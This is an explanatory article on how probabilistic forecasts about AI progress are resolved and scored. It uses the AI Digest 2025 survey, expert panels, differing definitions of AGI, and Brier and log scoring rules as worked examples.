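# How probabilistic forecasts about AI are resolved, scored and compared

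## What is needed to score a forecast about AI

A probabilistic forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a dated statement of how likely a development is, or what value a quantity will take, with the uncertainty given as a number. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the future since at least 2014. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the early surveys measured the range of opinion and did not ask questions that could later be marked right or wrong. Organisers of newer surveys ask about test scores, company revenue or the year a capability will arrive, and then check the answers against what happened.

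Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened, using a fixed rule that produces a number. Following one forecast from start to finish shows what scoring requires.

### One forecast from start to finish

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, published an online survey about AI in 2025. In one item, respondents predicted the "best performance" that any AI system would reach on FrontierMath by the end of that year. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) made up of several hundred mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the problems typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.

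People follow FrontierMath scores mainly to learn how good AI systems are getting at hard mathematics, and perhaps whether such systems will soon do technical research. That underlying fact is the *target* of the forecast. Nobody can measure it directly, so the organisers wrote a *question*, a statement of what people are forecasting, with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The benchmark score serves as a *proxy measure*, a measurable quantity used in place of the target.

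The score used to resolve a forecast can be a poor measure of the ability the forecast is meant to be about. Epoch AI, the research group that built the FrontierMath benchmark, notes that a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics. A forecaster could then predict the score correctly while misjudging the system's mathematical ability.

"Best performance" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether a system counts if it is very expensive to run or tries each problem a hundred times. The *resolution criteria*, the written rule and sources for settling the question, cover such cases. The full criteria appear in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market on the same question run by the trading site Manifold. Any AI system counts, with whatever tools and supporting software its developers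 give it, provided it has no systematic unfair advantage over the human experts. Its computing power may not cost more than paying a human to do the same task. It may not submit many answers and have the automatic grader pick the best one, because mathematicians have to commit to a single answer. If a system has seen the problems in training, the resolver can adjust or disqualify its score.

The next requirement is the *stated forecast*. Each respondent gave a percentage, and the median (the middle value when the answers are put in order) was 40%. This figure is a share of problems solved, not a probability.

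The date a forecast was made matters as much as its deadline. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The highest known score was 2% when it opened, but in December OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was some 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too low among those who answered afterwards. The 40% figure therefore combines two groups with different information, and neither group's median was nearly as close to the result. Individual rankings also depend on when people answered. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who answered before the o3 announcement, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered that early.

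A *resolver*, which can be a person, body or program, then applies the resolution criteria to decide what happened. This decision is the *resolution*. Here the resolver was Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped create the survey. Lifland also chose the scoring method, and for that reason stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. The resolution was 40.7%, from Epoch AI's own runs of the benchmark.

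The 24% starting figure, by contrast, came from OpenAI's internal tests; Epoch AI's highest result for o3 was about 18.7%. Forecasters who extrapolated from the starting figure were, in effect, predicting a different tester's result. This probably made little difference to the resolution, since OpenAI reported 40.3% for its December model, GPT-5.2 Thinking (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities*, 2025). Earlier in the year, the gap was wide enough that traders on Manifold argued at length over whether a company's in-house result should count at all.

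Computing a *score* requires both a forecast and a known outcome. A scoring rule is a formula that turns these into a number. On this survey's leaderboard, scores ranged from around −6 to 2, with higher scores being better.

### What a loose claim lacks

The claim "AGI is near" has a loose target but almost nothing else needed to score it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. "Near" could mean two years or twenty. The speaker has not said what a system must do to qualify, or who would judge it. The claim also includes no probability, so someone who thinks AGI slightly more likely than not and someone who is almost certain of it can use the same words.

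Suppose that in 2030 AI systems write nearly all software but cannot run a small business. Someone who predicted AGI by 2030 can say that it arrived, a critic can say that it did not, and each is right under their own definition of AGI. Murphy and colleagues identify the central problem with ambiguous questions as this ability of forecasters with opposing views to each claim to have been more accurate.

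Loose claims cannot be compared with one another either. Two people who say "AGI is near" and "AGI is far off" may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so a contest to forecast next year's benchmark scores would not settle their dispute.

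A vague claim can be turned into a question with some work. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
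- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The institute chose its own panel of forecasters to resolve the question. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system exists.

Someone can resolve this question, but it still differs from the target, which is whether AGI exists. The question is about what a panel will say, and a panel might say that AGI exists before it does, or only some time after.

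### Probabilities and quantiles

The answers to the AGI question came in two forms. One was the *probability forecast*, which people give for an event that either happens or does not. The median expert put the chance of a panel majority before 2100 at 80%. A single outcome cannot show whether 80% was the right number, since a careful forecaster should expect one in five such events not to happen. Over many forecasts, about eight in ten of the events to which someone gives 80% should occur.

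For a date or an amount, a *quantile forecast* is more useful. The forecaster names values that the answer will fall below with stated probabilities, often 25%, 50% and 75%. The experts' median answers for when the panel would agree, assuming that it ever did, were 2039, 2050 and 2065. People can easily leave out that assumption when they repeat the figures. A forecaster who gave the median answer to both questions, an 80% chance that the panel would ever agree and a 50% chance that it would do so by 2050 if it ever did, would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%.

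Quantiles can also show that a forecast is lopsided, which a single best guess cannot. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 would most likely be around $110 billion. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion, so the range extends $190 billion above the central estimate but only $50 billion below it.

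A group's forecasts vary because each forecaster is uncertain and because forecasters disagree, and the two can be hard to tell apart in reports. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's middle estimate (the 50% quantile) was 18%. The median answers for the 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%, which shows how uncertain a typical expert was. The experts also disagreed with each other, with a quarter of them giving a middle estimate of 9% or less and another quarter giving one above 30%. Across all such questions, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

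### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest ran the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* with the AI Futures Project, and Epoch AI helped to analyse the results. The organisers present the survey as a way to pre-register expectations, that is, to record forecasts before the outcomes are known. They recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, and had 421 after filtering the data. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varied; 353 people forecast FrontierMath and 317 forecast revenue.

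The respondents were not representative of the public or of the AI field. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and of those, 80% had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

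Five questions were about benchmarks somewhat relevant to AI research. Four were about whether OpenAI would raise its published ratings of how dangerous its models could be in particular areas. The last two were about the revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls. In the table, the median forecast is a probability for the questions on OpenAI's ratings and an expected value for the others.

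| Question (by the end of 2025) | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI cybersecurity rating rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
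| OpenAI chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI persuasion rating rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Annulled |
| OpenAI model autonomy rating rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

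The median respondent came close on most of the benchmark scores, had mixed results on OpenAI's ratings, predicted about half the actual revenue, and expected much more public concern than Gallup found. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, so the question about it has no outcome. It was annulled and does not count toward the scores.

Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the form gave them a starting figure that was too low. The $4.7 billion they saw relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still well short of $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from failing to foresee the growth.

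Respondents could also add a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified but only 57.7% of those for revenue. All the ranges on one question are checked against the same outcome, so a single surprise can make the whole group look overconfident.

### Other sources of AI forecasts

The AGI question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with funding from Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls. LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute plans to send out five or six questions a month for at least three years. In their account of the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were selected for top accuracy in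 earlier, mostly geopolitical, forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

The institute pays participants and adds prizes for accuracy. It also weights the experts' answers to match the pool it first invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of the experts who responded and 14% of those invited, but correcting for this barely changed the results. Some LEAP forecasts have already proved inaccurate. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

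The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts answered forecasting questions about catastrophes and human extinction, including those AI might cause. Hadshar describes the tournament in a post written with the institute. Participants deliberated in four stages and were rewarded for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Many of the tournament's questions reach decades ahead, which makes them much harder to score than a question about a benchmark result one year out.

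Forecasting platforms collect predictions continuously. Metaculus combines its users' estimates into a community forecast. On Manifold, people trade shares in outcomes and read the price as a probability. A share that pays 1 if the event happens and sells for 0.38 implies a chance of about 38%. Kalshi and Polymarket work similarly, but with real money. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes 2026 as the year such markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry.

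These forecasts change over time, so a comparison has to give the date of each one. Early in 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed a community estimate of 65.7% for the best FrontierMath score, from 15 forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* showed an estimate of 42.4%, from 22 forecasters. The first estimate missed the result by 25 percentage points and the second by less than two.

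Written scenarios are the least structured source of forecasts. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then increase rapidly. It is meant to show the single most likely course of events, not a median forecast. Some of its numbers can still be checked. For example, the story's leading AI company earns an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure for that month at around $65 billion.

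Most sentences in a scenario have no probability attached, however, and even if each event in a long scenario is likely, they are unlikely to all happen. Readers who want to judge a scenario therefore have to break it into separate claims. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, does this for *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and concludes that the technical claims held up while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. A reader who chose different sentences, or read them more strictly, could get a different result.

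## Making sure forecasters answer the same question

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports two forecasts by superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In 2022, their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060. A few months later, a larger group of superforecasters from the tournament put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%. The two questions described different achievements, and the forecasters gave a date for one and a probability for the other. Treating "advanced AI" and "AGI" as the same thing makes the forecasts look contradictory, because a median of 2060 means a 50% chance by that year.

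Two forecasts are directly comparable only if the event, the deadline, the form of the answer, the information available when the forecasters answered, and any conditions they assumed all match. Otherwise, two people can give different numbers even if they agree about AI, or the same number even if they disagree.

### Milestones reported as AGI

News reports on "AGI timelines" draw on questions with very different wordings. Two of the milestones below come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The AI Futures Project forecasts two others. The descriptions of the Metaculus questions follow Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Several questions include a Turing test, in which judges talk to a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

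| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work needed? | Must be cheaper than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes | Yes |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Whatever the occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Yes |
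| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering | No | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | An AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Easier AGI question (Metaculus) | An AI passes the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interprets ambiguous sentences, plays video games, passes a Turing test and explains its choices | No | No |
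| Harder AGI question (Metaculus) | An AI answers expert-level questions on any subject, passes programming interviews, assembles a Lego set, passes a Turing test and explains its choices | Yes | No |
| Advanced AI (2022 tournament) | One publicly known system passes a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, answers questions in many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and quickly learns a particular Atari game | No | No |

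The Automated Coder could arrive while most of the other milestones are still far off, because it concerns only one occupation and doesn't require the AI to be better than people at every part of that job. A company could meet the definition while keeping all its engineers, as long as losing the engineers would hurt less than losing the AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI covers nearly all mental work but no manual work, so it could exist even if no robot could wire a house. In that case, neither of the AI Impacts milestones would have been reached. If no robot could assemble the Lego set either, the harder Metaculus question would not have resolved positively. Conversely, a system could pass every test in that question and still be unable to perform surgery, or cost more to run than a surgeon.

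High-level machine intelligence seems to imply full automation of labour, since a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. It does not strictly imply the tournament's "advanced AI", because thousands of specialised machines could together do every task without any single system passing all four tests.

Superforecasters' answers for the same decade ranged from above 50% to below 4%, depending on which milestone the organisers asked about. Their 13% was for AGI, defined in the survey after the tournament as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that had transformed the world to a similar degree. They gave only a 3.8% chance by 2070 to "transformative AI", which the organisers defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record.

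Organisations sometimes misreport which event their forecasters were predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally gave 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" as the closest description of that progress. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the error.

An event can also change while its name stays the same. The maintainers of OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark in the AI Digest survey, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasts of "the OSWorld score" made in January and August could therefore refer to substantially different tests.

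### Deadlines and assumed conditions

Differences in deadline are easy to miss. AI Impacts asks some researchers how likely various milestones are within 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the longest period is 40 years, because the organisers used that number by mistake in an early survey and kept it so that results would stay comparable over time. The longest-range answers from 2023 therefore give probabilities for high-level machine intelligence by 2063 but for other milestones by 2073.

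We can sometimes rank forecasts that have different deadlines. The best score ever achieved on a benchmark cannot fall, so someone who expects 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 must expect at least 40% by the end of 2026. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026. If the two questions count the same results, Todd's forecast was more cautious, even though it allowed an extra year.

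Forecasters' answers also depend on the conditions they assume. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" when they forecast high-level machine intelligence, but gives no such instruction for full automation of labour. A researcher who fears a world war could reasonably give a later date for full automation for that reason alone.

Many AI forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030 if there is no slowdown, and 20% if there is one. If they think a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, their overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Another forecaster who says 50% without any condition agrees with them about the overall probability. But if a journalist drops the condition and reports 60% against 50%, the two will seem to disagree.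 Converting the conditional forecast to an overall probability requires knowing how likely the forecaster thinks a slowdown is, and forecasters often leave that out.

### How the form of a question changes experts' answers

The AI Impacts surveys give unusually good evidence of how much the form of a question affects the answers. The group has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (about 740), 2023 (2,778) and 2024. The organisers ask about the same milestone in different ways and assign the versions at random. Respondents who get different versions should therefore hold the same views on average, so any large gap between their answers probably comes from the question.

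AI Impacts' survey compares two ways of asking when a milestone will happen, one that fixes the probability and one that fixes the year. Half the respondents say how many years it will take before the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half give the probability that it will happen within set numbers of years. The survey's *FAQ* explains that each person gets the same version throughout, to reduce confusion.

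In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. If people had settled views, the two versions of the question would lead to the same dates. Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in earlier surveys. They do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The widely quoted result of the 2023 survey, a 50% chance by 2047, combines the answers of both groups.

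The second comparison, between tasks and occupations, produced a much larger gap. These are the years by which each survey's combined forecast reached a 10% and a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks: 10% | All tasks: 50% | All occupations: 10% | All occupations: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

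In 2023, 1,714 people forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and 774 forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation. The dates by which the two groups gave a 50% chance were 69 years apart, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks rules out a major disruption to science. Some respondents may have thought of manual work only when they read about occupations, or may have predicted when companies would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

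The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Having just thought of a job that is hard to automate, they may well give a later date for all occupations.

Changes over time are often more trustworthy than the dates, since the same wording presumably biases answers in the same direction each year. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, so researchers expected faster progress under both versions of the question. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016 and 202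 in 2022, so this may be mostly noise.

Another form of question asks whether people agree with a statement. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years are unlikely to explain such large differences. People seem more willing to agree with a prediction than to give it a probability of at least 50%.

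Comparing median forecasts from two surveys is safe only if both calculated the median in the same way. In September 2026, AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The corresponding forecast in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050. The later date in the newer survey may reflect a difference in method rather than greater pessimism. For the 2023 figure, the organisers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The median of individual dates can differ from this by several years.

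AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range because a single year hides much of the uncertainty. Its short summary gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. But this range still combines two questions that respondents answered very differently.

### Most likely, median and average dates

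Two people forecasting the same event may still summarise their views with different statistics. The *mode* is the single most likely date. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The *mean* is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probability.

The mean, median and mode of a symmetrical forecast are the same. Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone are usually lopsided, because the event cannot happen before today but obstacles could delay it for decades. The mode is therefore an early date, while the long tail of late dates makes the median later and the mean later still.

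A lognormal distribution, a standard curve for quantities with a long upper tail, shows how far apart they can be. Take one with a median of 5 years and a spread of 1 on the logarithmic scale:

- The mode is 5 × e⁻¹, or about 1.8 years.
- The median is 5 years.
- The mean is 5 × e^0.5, or about 8.2 years.

A forecaster with this view could truthfully say that the milestone's most likely arrival date is less than two years away, and also that it has only a 16% chance of arriving that soon. The mode is the single most likely date, but the milestone is far more likely to arrive at some later date.

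People misread *AI 2027* by mistaking a mode for a median. The scenario describes the path its authors considered most likely, so it reflects their mode, which Todd notes was earlier than their median. It dates events without giving probabilities, and its title contains a year. Readers used to timelines given as medians can easily assume that the authors thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. According to Epoch AI, Lifland, one of the authors, at one point had a median of around 2031. The authors therefore roughly expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the story.

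The most likely path to AGI may also not lead to the most likely date. For example, the single most likely path could lead to AGI in 2027, while many different paths lead to 2030 and are together more probable than all the paths to 2027.

News headlines often use another statistic, the early end of a range. According to the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Someone who gives that a 5% chance and someone who gives it 60% could both agree with the headline.

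### Turning a date into a probability

People often want to compare a median date with a probability for a particular year. Suppose one forecaster's median for a milestone is five years away, and another gives a 10% chance that it will happen within one year. To tell which of them expects faster progress, we need to know how the first forecaster spreads probability over time.

The simplest assumption is a constant *hazard*, meaning that if the event has not happened yet, its chance of happening in the coming year is always the same, h. The chance that it has not happened after five years is (1 − h)⁵. A median of five years means that this equals 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or 12.9%. On this assumption, the first forecaster expects slightly faster progress than the second.

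But a constant hazard suits events like earthquakes better than a technology that people are building step by step. If AI still lacks several abilities that it needs, the chance in the first year should be low and then rise. If it is only one idea away, and researchers will either find the idea soon or get stuck, the hazard should fall. All the distributions below have a median of five years:

| Assumption | Chance within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
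|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard falls (in proportion to 1/√time) | 26.7% | 35.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Constant hazard | 12.9% | 24.2% | 50% | 75.0% |
| Lognormal, as above | 5.4% | 18.0% | 50% | 75.6% |
| Hazard rises (in proportion to time) | 2.7% | 10.5% | 50% | 93.8% |

The one-year figure varies by a factor of ten, so readers can infer very little about the near future from a median alone. A second quantile helps a great deal. For example, a forecaster who gives a median of five years and a 10% chance within two years has effectively ruled out the first three rows.

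A constant hazard fits some real forecasts but fits others very badly. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A constant hazard from the survey date would put the 10% point in 2027, the same year the survey found. For the automation of all occupations, the same calculation puts the 10% point in 2037, which also matches the survey. The combined forecast averages people who expect the milestone very soon with people who expect it in a century, which raises the chance in the early years, so the match does not mean that the typical researcher believes in a constant hazard.

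The same method fails for the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, so a constant hazard would put the 5% point in about 2025 and the 95% point in the 2180s. Their median answers for those points were 2035 and 2120. They evidently thought that advanced AI was very unlikely at first and would become more likely over time, so the constant-hazard formula would have greatly overstated the chance they gave to an early arrival.

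### What forecasters knew when they answered

OpenAI announced its o3 results partway through the AI Digest survey, and the forecasts made before and after show how much new information can change a forecast. According to Epoch AI's figures, the median FrontierMath forecast was roughly 11% among people who answered before the announcement and 51% among those who answered after it. The median rose by about 40 points, although the best known score had risen by only 22. Early respondents expected a gain of about 9 points over the year, while later ones expected about 27, so the later group apparently expected faster progress as well as starting from a higher score. However, the two groups were different people and may have differed in other ways.

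The figures that organisers show to forecasters can also affect their forecasts. When the AI Digest survey opened, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55%, and o3 raised it to 71.7%. The organisers updated the figures on the form several weeks after opening, and Epoch AI found that some respondents with lower forecasts had reasoned from the old score. A forecast of 80% implies a gain of 25 points from the old score but about 8 from the new one, so two people could give the same forecast while one expected three times as much progress as the other.

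Recording the date of a forecast and the figures on the form shows what information was available to forecasters, but not whether they knew it. To keep the questions the same, AI Impacts' 2022 survey kept some milestones from 2016 that AI had already reached. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median expert in 2022 did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Alexander considers whether respondents assumed they had misunderstood the question, since nobody expects to be asked when AI will do something it has already done. But the experts did no better on five milestones that, according to the judges, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. They had expected those to take between four and ten years.

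### Translating one forecast into another

Forecasters rarely answer identical questions, so comparing their forecasts requires working out how the questions relate. The safest comparisons rely on logic alone. If reaching one milestone guarantees reaching another, the second must be at least as likely as the first by any given date. Hadshar points out that the tournament's "advanced AI" requires more than the easier Metaculus question but only some of what the harder one requires. At the end of October 2022, when the tournament closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. If the superforecasters had agreed with Metaculus users, their median for advanced AI would have fallen between those years, but it was 2060. The difference in wording therefore cannot explain the gap, and the superforecasters expected progress to be at least 20 years slower.

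Logic only gives a limit, though, so estimating an actual date requires a forecast of the gap between the two milestones. Alexander reports that Metaculus users expected one to five years between AI that met the criteria in the site's two AGI questions and AI that could beat people at everything. Adding this gap to the date for AGI assumes it will be the same length whether AGI comes early or late, which is doubtful if an early arrival would be a sign of rapid progress. Adding medians can also give the wrong total. For example, two independent waits, each with a constant hazard and a median of five years, have a combined median of about 12 years, not 10.

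A forecasting model can link questions that have no simple logical connection, but the answer then depends on the model's other assumptions. Cotra built a model that estimates when anyone could afford the computing power to train transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute put some of the superforecasters' answers into it, on matters such as the cost of computing, and kept Cotra's estimates of how much computing would be needed. The model then gave a chance of about 35% that someone could afford it by 2070. When the institute had asked superforecasters directly about transformative AI by that year, they said 3.8%. The definitions differed, since having enough computing power does not guarantee a jump in world output. But most of those superforecasters had also never endorsed Cotra's estimates, so the 35% cannot be treated as their forecast.

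## How scoring rules turn a probability and an outcome into a number

Once a question has been resolved, a scoring rule can show which of two people's forecasts was better, and by how much. Most probability forecasts get either a log score or a Brier score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Metaculus uses the log score, while Good Judgment Open, a geopolitical forecasting site, uses the Brier score.

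### The Brier score and the log score

Let p be the probability that a forecaster states, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- The Brier score is (p − x)².
- The log score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The Brier score and the log score are both penalties, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of 0.51. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.36 and 0.92. Some organisers, including AI Digest, reverse the sign so that higher is better.

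Some questions have more than two possible answers. LEAP's experts, for example, gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The log score uses only the probability given to the correct answer, while the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every answer. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows the difference with an imaginary football match. One forecaster gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The team wins. The second forecaster gets the better log score because they gave the win a higher probability. The first gets a slightly better Brier score because the second put 45% on a single wrong answer. The two scores can't rank forecasters differently on a yes-or-no question, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no".

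### Why both scores are proper

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score. To test a rule, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p.

For the Brier score, the forecaster expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The average is

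q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting honestly. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, contrasts this with trading profit. A trader can raise expected profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, whatever the quality of their other predictions.

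The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the penalty that even a forecaster who knows the true probability should expect. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance. A forecaster can therefore get a low score by answering easy questions, so comparing forecasters who answered different questions requires adjusting for difficulty.

For the log score, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope at p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only when p equals q, so the log score is strictly proper too.

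Plain absolute error, |p − x|, looks just as reasonable but fails the test. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

which is a straight line in p, so the lowest point is at one end. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and 0.40 for saying 100%. Under this rule, everyone who thinks an event more likely than not should claim to be certain of it.

These proofs are about the outcome the resolver records. If that record may be wrong, forecasters score best by predicting the record rather than the truth.

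They also assume that forecasters want the best expected score, which may not be true in a contest. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one event and a single prize. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. By reporting above 90%, the first forecaster would win if the event does happen, which they think has an 80% chance.

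Some forecasters have chosen their submissions to improve their ranking. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games said that they had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. MacKay was leading a football forecasting tournament with a few matches left and switched to more cautious probabilities than they had calculated, to protect the lead.

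Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores give a better chance of the prize. Most organisers rank forecasters by score instead, so anyone who mainly wants to top a leaderboard has some reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

### Scoring the survey's forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings

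The AI Digest survey's three resolved questions on OpenAI's risk ratings all came out as yes. This table scores the median forecasts that Epoch AI reports, leaving out the annulled question on persuasion:

| Rating | Median forecast | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rises to medium | 60% | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.400 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rises to high | 30% | 0.490 | 1.204 | 0.700 |
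| Model autonomy rises to medium | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.431 | 0.350 |
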